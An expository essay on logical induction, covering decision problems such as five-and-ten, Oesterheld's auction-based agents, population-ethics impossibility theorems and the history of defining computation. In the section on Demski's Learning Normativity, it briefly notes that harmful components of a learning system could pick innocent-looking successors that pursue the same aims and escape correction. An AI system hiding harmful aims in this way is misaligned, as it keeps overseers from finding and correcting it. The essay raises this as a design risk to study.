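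Before the agent learns the bit, its best plan is to take the $5 if the bit is 0 and the $10 if it is 1. This plan earns $5 in the first case and about $110 in the second, for an average of about $57.50. But once the agent knows that the bit is 0, taking the $5 earns it $5 less than taking the $10, so it takes the $10 in both cases and averages $10. People who refuse to answer questions only when they have something to hide make a similar mistake.

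A Bayesian agent can avoid this by choosing the plan that looks best under the probabilities it had before learning anything. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its early prices don't reflect a careful assessment of all the possibilities, and going back to them would discard the reasoning it has done since.

### Promises that the agent must test

Oesterheld and colleagues respond by dropping the counterfactual. In each round, their agent picks one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It sees only that reward, and the theory doesn't define rewards for the options it didn't pick.

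One reason for this is a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain ½ in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical truths and always took the better option would contradict itself, because it would know which option it was going to choose, and the other one would be better.

Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent by comparing it with a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and states a reward for choosing it, called its promise. The agent also chooses an option and estimates its reward. They call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

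**No overestimation.** Let eₜ be the agent's estimate in round t and rₜ its reward. As the number of rounds T grows, the average overestimate

[(e₁ - r₁) + (e₂ - r₂) + … + (e_T - r_T)] / T

must eventually stay below every positive number, however small.

Coverage requires the agent to have evidence for rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent can test a hypothesis only by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over the rounds that count as tests. This record must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

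Together, the conditions solve the five-and-ten problem. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 bill and promises a reward of 1, the value assigned to $10. Every test yields that reward, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be 1 from some round onwards. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, its average reward must also approach 1, which requires taking the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A belief that the $10 bill is worthless can't keep the agent from taking it, because a hypothesis makes promises only about the option it recommends.

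The promises are necessary because comparing average rewards can mislead. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives whichever number it picks. One policy always picks the largest number, while a second picks the smallest number above ½ if there is one. If the agent tries the first policy only when every number is below ½, and the second only when some number is above ½, the second earns more on average, even though it is the worse policy. A promise sets a separate standard for each round, so a hypothesis doesn't look bad just because the agent tested it when all the options were poor.

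### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their money. To give each one further chances, the agent also pays small allowances, for example 1/(n × i²) to hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, but the total paid per round shrinks to zero.

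This can be extremely slow. Suppose hypothesis number 1 recommends the $5 bill, number 10 recommends the $10 bill, and no others interfere. Number 10 must save more than ½ to win an auction, which takes over 10^21 rounds with these allowances. It then pays about ½, receives 1, and has enough to win from then on. A different allowance schedule could be faster, but the two conditions, like the logical induction criterion, don't limit how long this can take.

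The agent does much less computation each day than a logical inductor. In an interview with Filan (2023), Caspar Oesterheld explained that the auction only has to find the highest bid, with no search for balancing prices. The agent needs barely more time than the hypotheses it considers. It can't need less, because a hypothesis with enough time to simulate the agent could always promise a reward of 1 for an action the agent won't take, and the agent would never test it.

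Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can identify an option that guarantees some reward, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that high. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, it therefore learns to take the certain ½. A similar theorem covers unpredictable rewards. For example, one option's reward might be a distant binary digit of pi and the other's a known amount. If the digits are pseudorandom, the agent learns to choose the digit when the known amount is below ½ and the known amount when it is above ½.

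The agent also learns to take only one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee its exploratory choices as well as its ordinary ones. In Garrabrant's version, the inductor makes the prediction and can't foresee exploratory choices, so the agent isn't guaranteed to learn this.

Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They can also end up defecting nearly all the time. More generally, they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee by itself. The two conditions don't determine which of these patterns occurs, just as the logical induction criterion doesn't determine a probability for the consistency of arithmetic.

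### Why testing a decision costs more than testing a forecast

A logical inductor receives theorems from the deductive process regardless of what it believes. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues has no such source, so it has to act to get feedback. In the interview, Oesterheld explains the difference by comparing predictions with advice. You can ignore someone's predictions and still check later whether they were right, but if you ignore their advice to exercise more, you will never learn whether it was good. A market can also give a new trader a tiny amount of money, which hardly affects its prices, but an agent can't follow a new recommendation to a tiny degree, so it suffers the full result if the recommendation is terrible.

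The agent also never stops testing. Even when betting on coin tosses, it gives every possible answer infinitely often, although it gives the wrong ones in an ever smaller share of rounds. A logical inductor's probabilities, by contrast, converge.

Many experts on learning use a different standard, regret, which is the gap between an agent's reward and the reward the best available strategy would have given. Calculating regret requires assigning a value to the options not taken, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can be harmful. In their example, an agent takes option A with probability p. Option A gives a reward of ¼ + p/2, and option B always gives p/4 more. The agent gets ¾ if it always takes A and ¼ if it always takes B. But the expected regret is p²/4, so an agent that minimizes regret never takes A and gets the lowest possible reward.

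When nothing would otherwise show whether a counterfactual claim is true, a theory of this kind must either require tests or leave the claim unjudged. Tests work for choices that come up repeatedly and soon show their results. The theory counts only the current round's reward, so by its standard an option with a high reward now would be a good choice even if it ruined the next thousand rounds. Oesterheld suggests paying winning bidders gradually out of later rewards, but hasn't worked this out in detail. Someone who chooses a career once can't test the alternatives infinitely often, and the theory's conditions permit any choice in a single round.

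Moral theories are also hard to test, because a person who acts on one sees what happens next but must already have a standard for judging whether the result is good. Testing can show which policies bring high rewards, but it cannot show what should count as a reward.

### Filling the gap without a test

Other researchers have tried to give the untaken action a value. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a sequence of agents that learn from what others in the sequence did and what various traders had predicted. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that a bookie can make a Dutch book against anyone whose counterfactual expectations differ from their conditional ones. If so, conditional expectations would be the right guide after all, though according to the post they still lead to silly choices in a problem called Troll Bridge.

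In the troll bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses as a result of inconsistent reasoning. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to destruction. It would then cross only if its reasoning were inconsistent, in which case the troll would destroy the bridge. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The agent therefore never crosses, although the bridge is safe for a consistent agent.

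*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a prior, instead of a test, to evaluate actions that are never taken. When an agent considers an action it is certain not to take, it infers that it must be in a different universe from the one it believed in, and estimates the result from the prior probabilities of the other possible universes. Two of these agents can rationally cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each may infer that if it defected, the other would too. The paper acknowledges that evaluating such deviations "requires making assumptions". If neither agent ever defects, neither will learn whether its assumption was right.

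## Population ethics: what coherence settles and what it leaves open

Population ethics is the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and in how well people live. Nobody can test whether a world of ten billion flourishing people is better than a far larger world of people whose lives are barely worth living. But philosophers have produced many proofs that some answers to such questions conflict with others, and a logical inductor can use these proofs even if nothing ever settles the questions.

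Most of them start from the repugnant conclusion, which Derek Parfit named in 1984. It is the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living is better. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept this, because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any large amount.

Some philosophers accept Parfit's repugnant conclusion, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, considers a "very repugnant conclusion" that he thinks is much harder to accept. On this view, for any population with excellent lives and any number of people in torment, the tormented people together with enough people whose lives are barely worth living form a better population than the one with excellent lives. Someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness could accept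 Parfit's conclusion but reject this one.

### Five conditions that can't all be true

Arrhenius has developed six theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations meets every condition in some set of plausible conditions. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas gives short proofs of them, including a 2003 theorem with five conflicting conditions.

Thomas measures how well a whole life goes in whole numbers. A life at level 0 is neutral for the person who lives it, lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living, and lives at some high level A or above are excellent. One step on the scale is a tiny difference, comparable to the pleasure of eating a gram of chocolate. The relation "at least as good as" is transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The conditions are:

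- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations have the same size, with everyone in one at level x and everyone in the other at a higher level y, the second is better.
- **Dominance addition.** Take a population in which everyone is at the same level. Raising them all to a higher level, while adding any number of new people at some positive level, produces a population at least as good.
- **General non-elitism.** For any level x and any level z at least two steps below it, there is a number G such that lowering one person from x to x - 1 and raising G people from z to x - 1 produces a population at least as good, whoever else exists.
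- **General non-extreme priority.** For any level z above the lowest, there is a number G such that lowering one person from z to z - 1 and raising G people from level 1, 2 or 3 to any level from A upwards produces a population at least as good, whoever else exists.
- **Avoidance of the very repugnant conclusion.** For some numbers n and m and some negative level z, no population consisting of m people at level z and any number of people at level 3 is better than n people at level A.

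To see the conflict, take any n people at level A. By egalitarian dominance, raising them all to A + 1 makes the population better. By dominance addition, raising them again to A + 2 and adding a vast number of people at level 1 makes it no worse. Then lower m of the newcomers, one step at a time, to any negative level z, and at each step raise enough other newcomers from level 1 to A + 2. By non-extreme priority, each step makes the population no worse.

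Finally, we lower everyone at A + 2 to level 3, one step at a time, while raising the remaining newcomers to level 3. Non-elitism implies that this also makes things no worse. The result is m people in torment and everyone else at level 3, which by transitivity is better than the original n excellent lives. Since the argument works for every n, m and z, it contradicts the fifth condition.

The population required can be enormous, because newcomers who rise early in the last stage have to come down again with everyone else. Even if one person's gain always makes up for one person's small loss, the population doubles with each step. If A is 100, there are 99 steps, and the final population must be about 6 × 10^29 for each person at the top.

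Arrhenius prefers a later theorem that replaces dominance addition with a weaker condition. The new condition requires only that, for some number of terrible lives, adding them is never better than adding any number of good ones. Thomas found a mistake in the published proof and repaired it by slightly changing another condition. Such details matter for betting because someone who sells shares based on a faulty proof isn't guaranteed a profit. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) explores ways to avoid a related conflict while keeping the standard axioms of population economics.

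### A bet against all five

No published work seems to have applied logical induction to these conditions, but the calculation is simple. At most four of the five are true, so a set of five shares, one in each condition, is worth at most $4. A philosopher who finds each condition 90% likely prices the set at $4.50. A trader who sells the set at that price gains at least 50 cents. As with the three claims about free will, the trader gains even if nobody ever finds out which condition is false, so a logical inductor's price for the set must converge to $4 or less.

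The philosopher can avoid the loss by lowering every probability to 80%. Keeping four conditions at 100% and lowering the other to zero works equally well, since both sets of probabilities add up to 4. Coherence doesn't favor either response, and it doesn't favor any particular condition for rejection, because one can keep any four by giving up the other:

| Theory of which population is better | The only condition it violates |
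|---|---|
| The one with more total welfare | Avoidance of the very repugnant conclusion |
| The one with higher average welfare | Dominance addition |
| The one with less total suffering, with total happiness as a tiebreaker | General non-extreme priority |
| The one with more lives at level A or above, with total welfare as a tiebreaker | General non-elitism |
| Neither, because all populations are equally good | Egalitarian dominance |

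Someone who divides their confidence equally among these theories gives each condition 80%, while someone certain of the first theory gives four conditions 100% and the fifth zero. The theorem requires doubt about the five conditions to total at least 100 percentage points, and any way of dividing that doubt among them is coherent.

Few people would choose the last theory, but some philosophers argue for rejecting other conditions. Simon Knutsson, for example, thinks it would be immoral to make happy people happier at the expense of someone who is suffering. He therefore rejects the idea behind non-extreme priority, and thinks Arrhenius's theorems pose no problem for his view.

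A logical inductor could come close to any of these divisions, but it might not be able to reach certainty. If its axioms state only basic properties of "at least as good as", such as transitivity, then each of the five conditions is independent of them, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it. The consistency of arithmetic is independent in the same way. The inductor could still settle near 99% for four conditions and 1% for the other.

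The nearest published calculation is by Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He considers theorems in which n principles require each population in a cycle to be at least as good as the one before. At least one principle must fail, so the probabilities of failure add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With five principles, at least one has a 20% or greater chance of being wrong. Eckersley also considers leaving some populations incomparable. At least two comparisons in the cycle must then be left open, because if only one is, the others imply it by transitivity.

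Besides the five conditions, Thomas's proof relies on transitivity, which some philosophers reject, and on the assumption that finitely many tiny steps lead from an excellent life to a terrible one. Someone unsure of these can treat them as two more claims, and the seven probabilities must then add up to at most 6. At 90% each they add up to 6.3, so the trader still gains 30 cents. But ten claims that can't all be true can each have a probability of 90%, because their total is then 9, the maximum allowed. So someone can coherently be fairly confident of every premise in a long argument and still reject its conclusion.

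### What could supply the answers

A logical inductor needs a deductive process that reveals moral truths if it is to do more than keep its probabilities consistent. The process must be a program that never withdraws a sentence.

One option is to supply moral axioms. If the axioms imply that more total welfare is always better, the process will list the consequences of this view, and the inductor will learn to anticipate many of them. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) illustrates the formal part of the task by encoding Parfit's mere addition paradox, a precursor of Arrhenius's theorems, in higher-order logic, which is suitable for computer proof tools.

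But the choice of axioms decides the answers. If total welfare is an axiom, the price of avoiding the very repugnant conclusion falls to $0, and if average welfare is, it rises to $1. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to adopt any of the disputed principles outright while people are so uncertain and divided about them. A mistaken axiom would also be permanent. Before Arrhenius's theorem, a careful philosopher might have entered all five conditions as self-evident. Once the deductive process exposed the contradiction among them, the logical induction criterion would no longer rule out any prices.

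People's considered judgments, meaning those they make calmly and with time to think, are closer to what philosophers work from. The process can't list these judgments as truths, because people disagree and change their minds. It could instead list reports of them, such as "on May 3, most of the panel accepted dominance addition", which remain true even if the panel later changes its mind.

The inductor would then learn to predict what people endorse rather than what is true. A panel might accept all five conditions, at least until someone shows it the proof. Prices of 95 cents for each of the five sentences "the panel will accept this condition" are therefore coherent, although they add up to $4.75. The $4 limit applies only to the prices of the conditions themselves, and the panel's votes don't settle whether those conditions are true.

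Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a similar problem in existing prediction markets. When there is no fixed way to settle a question, traders often end up predicting whether someone will prove a claim rather than whether it is true. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose a market in which traders submit evidence with their bets, and this evidence can settle the bets if no outside answer arrives. In ethics, the difficulty would then be agreeing on what counts as good evidence.

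A recent change of opinion shows why the difference matters. According to *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed in the journal *Utilitas* that population ethics should stop requiring theories to avoid the repugnant conclusion. A market that predicts endorsement should respond directly to their statement, while a market in moral truth should respond only to the extent that the statement or the reasons behind it are evidence about which theory is right.

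Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every candidate theory implies a repugnant conclusion in some case, so repugnance can't help anyone choose between theories. This includes the average view, which seems to avoid the problem. Suppose 1,000 people already live at level -50. Adding ten people at level 100 raises the average only to about -48.5, while adding 100,000 people at level 3 raises it to about 2.5, so the average view favors adding the 100,000 people with lives barely worth living.

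The most ambitious option is for the process to list what people would conclude after deliberating for a very long time with all the relevant facts and no bias. This is the best case for using logical induction in ethics. If a program could simulate the deliberation, its conclusions would be like remote digits of pi, and the inductor could learn to predict them long before the simulation reached them.

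Nobody has such a program, though, and its designers would have to decide who deliberates, which arguments they hear first and when they stop. One simulation might end up favoring total welfare, another average welfare, and a third might never reach a conclusion. Even a clear result would show only what a certain procedure leads to. We could treat it as the moral truth only if the procedure were reliable, or if moral truth were whatever such a procedure would produce.

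### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have long had a method for working without a fixed source of answers. In 1955, Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of inference by their fit with the inferences they accept, and justify particular inferences by their fit with the rules. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in 1971 and called the result reflective equilibrium. A person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases, any of which can be revised, and changes whichever seem less secure until the two agree.

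Bayes' theorem provides a simple model of this. Suppose someone suspects that adding people can sometimes make the world worse, and so gives dominance addition a probability of 70%. They give each of the other four conditions 99% and treat the five as independent. On learning that the conditions can't all be true, they should lower dominance addition to about 8% and the others only to about 97%. If they had instead started with 90% for each condition, they should lower each to about 76%.

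The same theorem leads these two people to different views because they started with different degrees of confidence. A logical inductor's early prices are too arbitrary to replace those initial degrees of confidence.

The standard objection to relying on coherence is that consistent beliefs may still be false. Each of the five theories in the table is consistent, but at most one is right. Reaching equilibrium therefore seems to show only that someone has removed the conflicts from their beliefs.

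Defenders reply that the method starts from considered judgments, which have some credibility of their own, and not from arbitrary beliefs. Agreement then adds to this credibility, as it does among witnesses. Suppose five independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If all five agree, the probability that they are right is about 88%. But if each is right only half the time, their agreement is no evidence that they are right. And if four of them copied the fifth, the probability is still 60%.

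People's moral judgments may be less independent than they look. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the argument that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in ways that make them unreliable. If people share a moral intuition because they inherited it from the same ancestors, a million people having it may be little more evidence for it than one person having it.

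Another reply is that mathematics is no better off than population ethics, because mathematicians also accept axioms partly for their consequences. This reply has some merit, but computations provide at least some independent checks on arithmetic, and population ethics has no comparable test. For example, if an axiom implies that a certain program never halts, and the program halts, the axiom is false.

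### When any feedback may be mistaken

Each of these possible sources of answers requires the designers to trust something completely. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski asks how a machine could learn what is correct when nothing deserves that trust. His main example is language. The rules in grammar books have exceptions, real speech contains mistakes, and native speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. All three provide information about correct usage, though none defines it, and nearly everyone learns it. Demski compares linguists to philosophers, who can struggle for years to define a concept that people already apply well.

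Demski wants a learner that can later reject any piece of feedback as wrong. Jeffrey's rule helps, but someone has to choose the claim's new probability. He prefers "virtual evidence", which specifies only how strongly a report supports a claim. A report that favors a claim by 4 to 1 raises a probability of 50% to 80%, but raises 20% only to 50%, so the learner's other reasons still affect the result.

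The learner should also be able to reinterpret what people tell it. It might discover that a teacher's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that people who call something "weird" sometimes mean it is bad. In population ethics, it might decide that people who find a conclusion repugnant are having trouble imagining very large numbers.

Methods of learning can be mistaken too. If a machine learns human values, its designers must still specify how it learns them. If it also learns how to learn, they must specify how it does that. Demski therefore wants it to learn at all these levels and to apply lessons from one level to the others. People should also be able to criticize how it reached an answer and how it handles criticism.

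Demski's first attempt uses quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the top 1% of a set of options that is probably safe, instead of always taking the highest-rated option. Other quantilizers choose the ratings, the safe set and the percentage, and so on without end. He looks for a probability distribution over these components that another round of choosing would leave unchanged. This kind of reflective equilibrium faces a similar objection, since he expects many of the stable distributions to be "crazy".

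Demski found two other serious problems with the scheme. Its designers permanently set the effect of each piece of feedback, so the learner can't reinterpret it. Harmful components present at the start could also choose innocent-looking successors that achieve the same harmful aims, which would make the original components hard to find and correct.

Demski has continued this work in a sequence of posts called *Pointing at Normativity*. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* presents the project partly as a way to recover from errors that people introduce. *Complete Feedback* returns to logical induction and suggests letting an AI system's trainer add any trader to the market. The most recent post in the sequence, on judgments, also treats evidence as a sort of trader. Demski sees no sharp line between traders that try to profit by predicting prices and traders that spend money to make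 prices reflect what they have observed.

A market like this could use moral intuitions without treating them as completely reliable. An intuition could enter as a trader that buys shares in "the very repugnant conclusion is false", and could later lose influence. But if nothing ever settles the question, traders can gain or lose only through later prices, which depend on what other traders do, so an intuition might gain influence just because it is popular. Demski thinks some modified version of the logical induction criterion will support the approach, but he agreed with a commenter on *Complete Feedback* that the idea needs a better explanation, with the mathematics spelled out. Another commenter objected that logical induction deals with beliefs, while getting an AI system to accept correction is about its desires.

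### Realist and anti-realist readings

The bet against the five conditions also shows different things depending on whether moral judgments are more like beliefs or more like desires. Moral realists, who hold that there are facts about which populations are better, whatever anyone thinks, can read the prices as ordinary probabilities and the theorem as the discovery that at least one of five plausible claims is false. Eckersley notes that such probabilities make sense if there is a correct ranking that people don't know, even if they can never know it.

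Coherence doesn't settle which condition is false, but realists needn't expect it to, since it doesn't settle whether Peano arithmetic is consistent either. Realists do need to explain how anyone could find out which condition to reject, and why moral intuitions would be better than guesses.

Constructivists, who are usually classed as anti-realists, hold that a moral claim is true if people would accept it after suitable reflection. On this view, the 80% probability for dominance addition is the probability that reflection would lead people to accept it. If two groups would reach different coherent views, each may be right by its own standard. Under constructivism, the $4 limit applies only if reflection removes all contradictions from people's views.

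The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) describes three responses to theorems like Arrhenius's: abandoning a condition, explaining away the theorem's significance, or becoming a moral skeptic, at least about populations. An extreme skeptic might hold that no population is better than, or equally as good as, a different one. This skeptic would give the first four conditions a probability of 0, since each claims that some population is better than, or at least as good as, a different one. The fifth would get a probability of 1, because it only denies that one population is better than another. These prices add up to 1, and no trader can profit from them.

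Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes, such as preferences, and don't describe facts. They can still object to accepting all five conditions, because someone who did could keep losing money forever. Someone who accepts every step of the proof should be willing to pay a little to exchange the n excellent lives for the final population. If they also prefer the excellent lives, they should be willing to pay again to change back, and the cycle could repeat. Giving up any one of the five conditions would stop the losses.

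## What is a computation? A question that needed a new concept

Arrhenius could prove that his conditions conflict because they were already precise. Other questions are too vague to prove much about. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true however one interprets its symbols. Someone who finds such a procedure can just present it, but proving that there isn't one is harder because this is a claim about every possible procedure, and in 1930 nobody had said exactly what a procedure was.

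Logicians had only an informal notion of computation, in which a function is effectively calculable if a person can work out its value for any input by following fixed rules, without insight. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each published an exact definition, and nearly all logicians eventually accepted that these definitions capture the informal notion. They did so without an experiment, and without a proof from agreed axioms, because none of those axioms mentioned effective calculability. Few conceptual questions have ended in such wide agreement, so this one is a good test of whether logical induction covers conceptual reasoning.

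### Why Gödel rejected Church's definition

Church had invented the lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions and applying them to one another. In about 1934, he suggested to Gödel that the effectively calculable functions are exactly those that the lambda calculus can define. Gödel found this "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote in 1935. Church offered to prove that his definition covered any other that Gödel found even partly satisfactory. Gödel's only idea at the time was to leave effective calculability undefined, write down axioms for its generally accepted properties, and see what followed.

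The evidence for Church's proposal then improved. Gödel himself defined the general recursive functions, whose values one can derive from a set of equations by substituting numbers for variables and replacing equals with equals. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda calculus can define exactly these functions.

Kleene had also tried to refute the proposal with a standard trick. Given a list of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one defines a new function whose value at n is fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone who can calculate the functions on the list can calculate the new one, but it differs from all of them, so the list has left out a calculable function. The trick fails against the lambda calculus because some definitions in the calculus lead to calculations that never end, and no mechanical method can identify and remove all of these. If the new function has definition number k, its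 value at k would have to be one more than itself, but the calculation at k never ends, so there is no contradiction. Kleene later recalled that this made him a supporter of the proposal overnight.

Church's 1936 paper added a general argument that if every step of a calculation is recursive, so is the function it calculates. But this assumes for each step much of what Church wanted to show for whole calculations. Gödel remained unconvinced, although one of the two equivalent definitions was his own. Their equivalence shows that they include the same functions, but both might still have left out some calculable ones.

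### Turing's human computer

In 1936, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing asked what such a person can do in a single step with a pencil and squared paper. They can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. They can take in only a few symbols at a glance, so they have to count to check whether two long rows of nines are the same length. Turing argued that they also have only finitely many states of mind, for much the same reason. Their work can then be divided into steps in which they change a symbol, look at a nearby square or enter a new state of mind. The current state and the symbols in view determine what happens next.

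A finite table can therefore describe the whole method. Someone with 100 states of mind who uses 12 symbols and looks at one square at a time can face only 1,200 different situations, so 1,200 lines of instructions are enough. A simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape can follow the same table. For readers who disliked the idea of states of mind, Turing added that the person could stop after any step and leave a note explaining how to continue, and this note could replace the state of mind.

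Turing proved that no such machine can solve Hilbert and Ackermann's problem. Church had already published a proof based on his own definition, and Turing showed that the two definitions are equivalent, but Gödel later said that only Turing's paper had completely convinced him that the definition was right. Examples and failed refutations suggest that a definition isn't too narrow, but a later example could still show that it is. Turing instead argued from the limits on a person who follows rules that his definition covers everything such a person can calculate.

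Logicians still disagreed about how strong this reasoning was. Turing's student Robin Gandy regarded it as the proof of a theorem about human calculators. Emil Post, who independently published a very similar model in 1936, called the equivalence a working hypothesis and complained that treating it as a definition hides the need to keep testing it.

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one "explication". The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, useful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allow. It needn't match ordinary usage everywhere. For example, zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales because it supports more general laws. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, accordingly treats Carnap's mature work as a form of engineering.

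Carnap thought that one explication can be more satisfactory than another, but that it makes little sense to ask whether one is strictly correct. Gödel thought that a sharp concept of mechanical procedure had existed all along, and that people before Turing had seen it unclearly. If Gödel was right, a logician in 1930 could have been uncertain about which definition was in fact correct. On Carnap's view, the logician was choosing a definition, and could be uncertain only about how well each one would work.

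### What a logical inductor could have done in 1930

No published work seems to have applied logical induction to this case, but the theorems suggest what would happen. However, the logical induction criterion refers to computable prices and efficiently computable traders, so nobody could have stated it precisely before computation was defined. Still, suppose a logical inductor had been running in 1930 on the axioms of set theory, whose language can describe functions directly.

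The inductor assigns prices to sentences in the language of set theory, which can describe Turing's machines. The axioms prove that none of these machines solves Hilbert and Ackermann's problem, so the price of the sentence stating this would converge to $1, and could be close to $1 before anyone had thought of a Turing machine. But the sentence would be one long string of symbols among infinitely many, and its high price wouldn't show that it answered a question people were asking.

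One could connect the sentence to that question by adding the word "calculable" to the language without defining it. A logical inductor's language is fixed from the start, but it can include any number of spare symbols that do not appear in the axioms. This resembles Gödel's suggestion to Church, with the inductor assigning probabilities to all the possible axioms at once.

None of these possibilities gets probability zero just because nobody has thought of it. Uniform non-dogmatism applies to any list of axioms about "calculable" that a computer can generate and that is consistent with set theory. For each such list, there is a positive number ε such that the limiting probability of the first n axioms all being true is at least ε for every n. The proof works like the one for single sentences, except that the trader buys shares in longer and longer parts of the list as their prices fall.

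The inductor therefore gives some probability to the right theory, but also to many wrong ones. One wrong theory is that the calculable functions are the primitive recursive ones, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions it fixes before they start. Ackermann's function is a counterexample, because anyone can calculate it by following fixed rules, but it isn't primitive recursive. If the designers list "Ackermann's function is calculable" as an axiom, the probability of this theory falls to zero.

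Examples like this can't refute a theory that counts too many functions as calculable. For instance, the theory that every function definable in arithmetic is calculable agrees with every example of a calculable function that anyone could have given in 1930. A counterexample would have to be a specific function that nobody can calculate, and it is hard to prove that a function can't be calculated without first defining calculation.

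Turing's premises do rule out the broad theory. One could write them as axioms, using more spare symbols for the person's states of mind and the squares in view. Wilfried Sieg, and later Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich, published axioms of roughly this sort from which Turing's conclusion follows. An inductor conditioned on such axioms would become certain of the conclusion.

But the criterion doesn't favor those premises. As with the consistency of arithmetic, one logical inductor could end up 98% sure of Turing's account and another 98% sure of the broad theory. If the deductive process listed logicians' verdicts, the inductor would only learn to predict what logicians accept, as with the panel in population ethics. In 1934, Gödel's verdict would have counted against Church's definition, although the definition was right.

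In a note from 1972, Gödel raised a related objection to Turing's assumption of finitely many states of mind, if Turing meant it to cover all thinking and not just rule-following. He argued that the mind keeps developing, because people come to understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them and keep acquiring new ones. A logical inductor also changes as new traders join every day, but they all come from a list fixed at the start. Whether this kind of change differs in principle from what people do depends on whether a program could also generate every new concept a person might form.

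### Philosophy as work without an established method

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they try to answer questions for which they have no established method. He thinks philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, but very slowly, so people have got more out of it by using it to find faster methods. For example, they worked out how to do science instead of settling each scientific question philosophically.

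A commenter on Dai's post distinguishes philosophy from mathematics by how arguments are checked. Mathematicians can break a proof into steps that everyone accepts, so checking it is quick. In philosophy, someone may always think of a new argument against a step, and then another against that argument. A problem moves from philosophy to mathematics once people agree on axioms and an exact statement of it, as happened with Hilbert and Ackermann's problem in 1936. On this account, logical induction mainly concerns problems after that move, when there are axioms to reason from.

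Dai also compares philosophy to a machine that can revise its answer any number of times. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such machines, and counts a problem as solved if the machine eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct. Nobody can tell whether the current answer is the last one. A logical inductor is similar, although Dai's post doesn't make the comparison. Its prices converge, but no general method can determine when they are close to their limits. The limit is correct for provable sentences, but the prices can settle on a wrong answer to a question like the meaning of "calculable".

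Dai suggests a model of philosophical reasoning with three parts. People propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate existing ones, and what they learn changes how they do both. He worries that AI developers will imitate only the evaluation, because there are few examples of new philosophical ideas to learn from and nobody can observe the changes in a philosopher's mind. Logical induction has a counterpart to each of the three. The algorithm gets its proposals by going through a list of all fast programs, evaluates them by their profits, and lets the successful ones make larger bets. But success doesn't change which program comes next. Turing seems to have found his analysis by thinking about what was wrong with existing answers, whereas the algorithm would reach a similar idea only when it got to the right program in the list.

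One of Dai's commenters hopes to build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and check them against human reasoning that the models haven't seen. Dai replies that the models could fail on whole classes of problems that nobody has yet noticed. A set of test questions from 1930, for instance, might not have included any that required a new definition of calculation.

### Does logical induction make reasoners better at philosophy?

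The blog post *My take on agent foundations* (zhukeepa, 2018) argues that the logical induction criterion matters more than the algorithm. It claims that meeting the criterion is exactly what a reasoner needs to avoid getting stuck forever in an "epistemic pit", because any permanent mistake is a pattern that some trader could exploit forever. This is too strong if permanent mistakes include all lasting false beliefs, since an inductor could stay 98% sure that arithmetic is inconsistent without any trader being able to exploit that belief. The claim is more plausible for mistakes that bets can eventually expose.

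A commenter replied that research on logical uncertainty is itself philosophy, and that solving all its open problems wouldn't produce a machine that is good at philosophy. Zhukeepa answered that philosophy is like science with very sparse and noisy data. The data are intuitions about what a concept should mean, and the theories are definitions that fit them. The desiderata for reasoning under logical uncertainty are such intuitions, and the logical induction criterion is a definition that fits most of them. The commenter asked where the intuitions come from, since people have different ones, and having good ones seems to be part of being good at philosophy.

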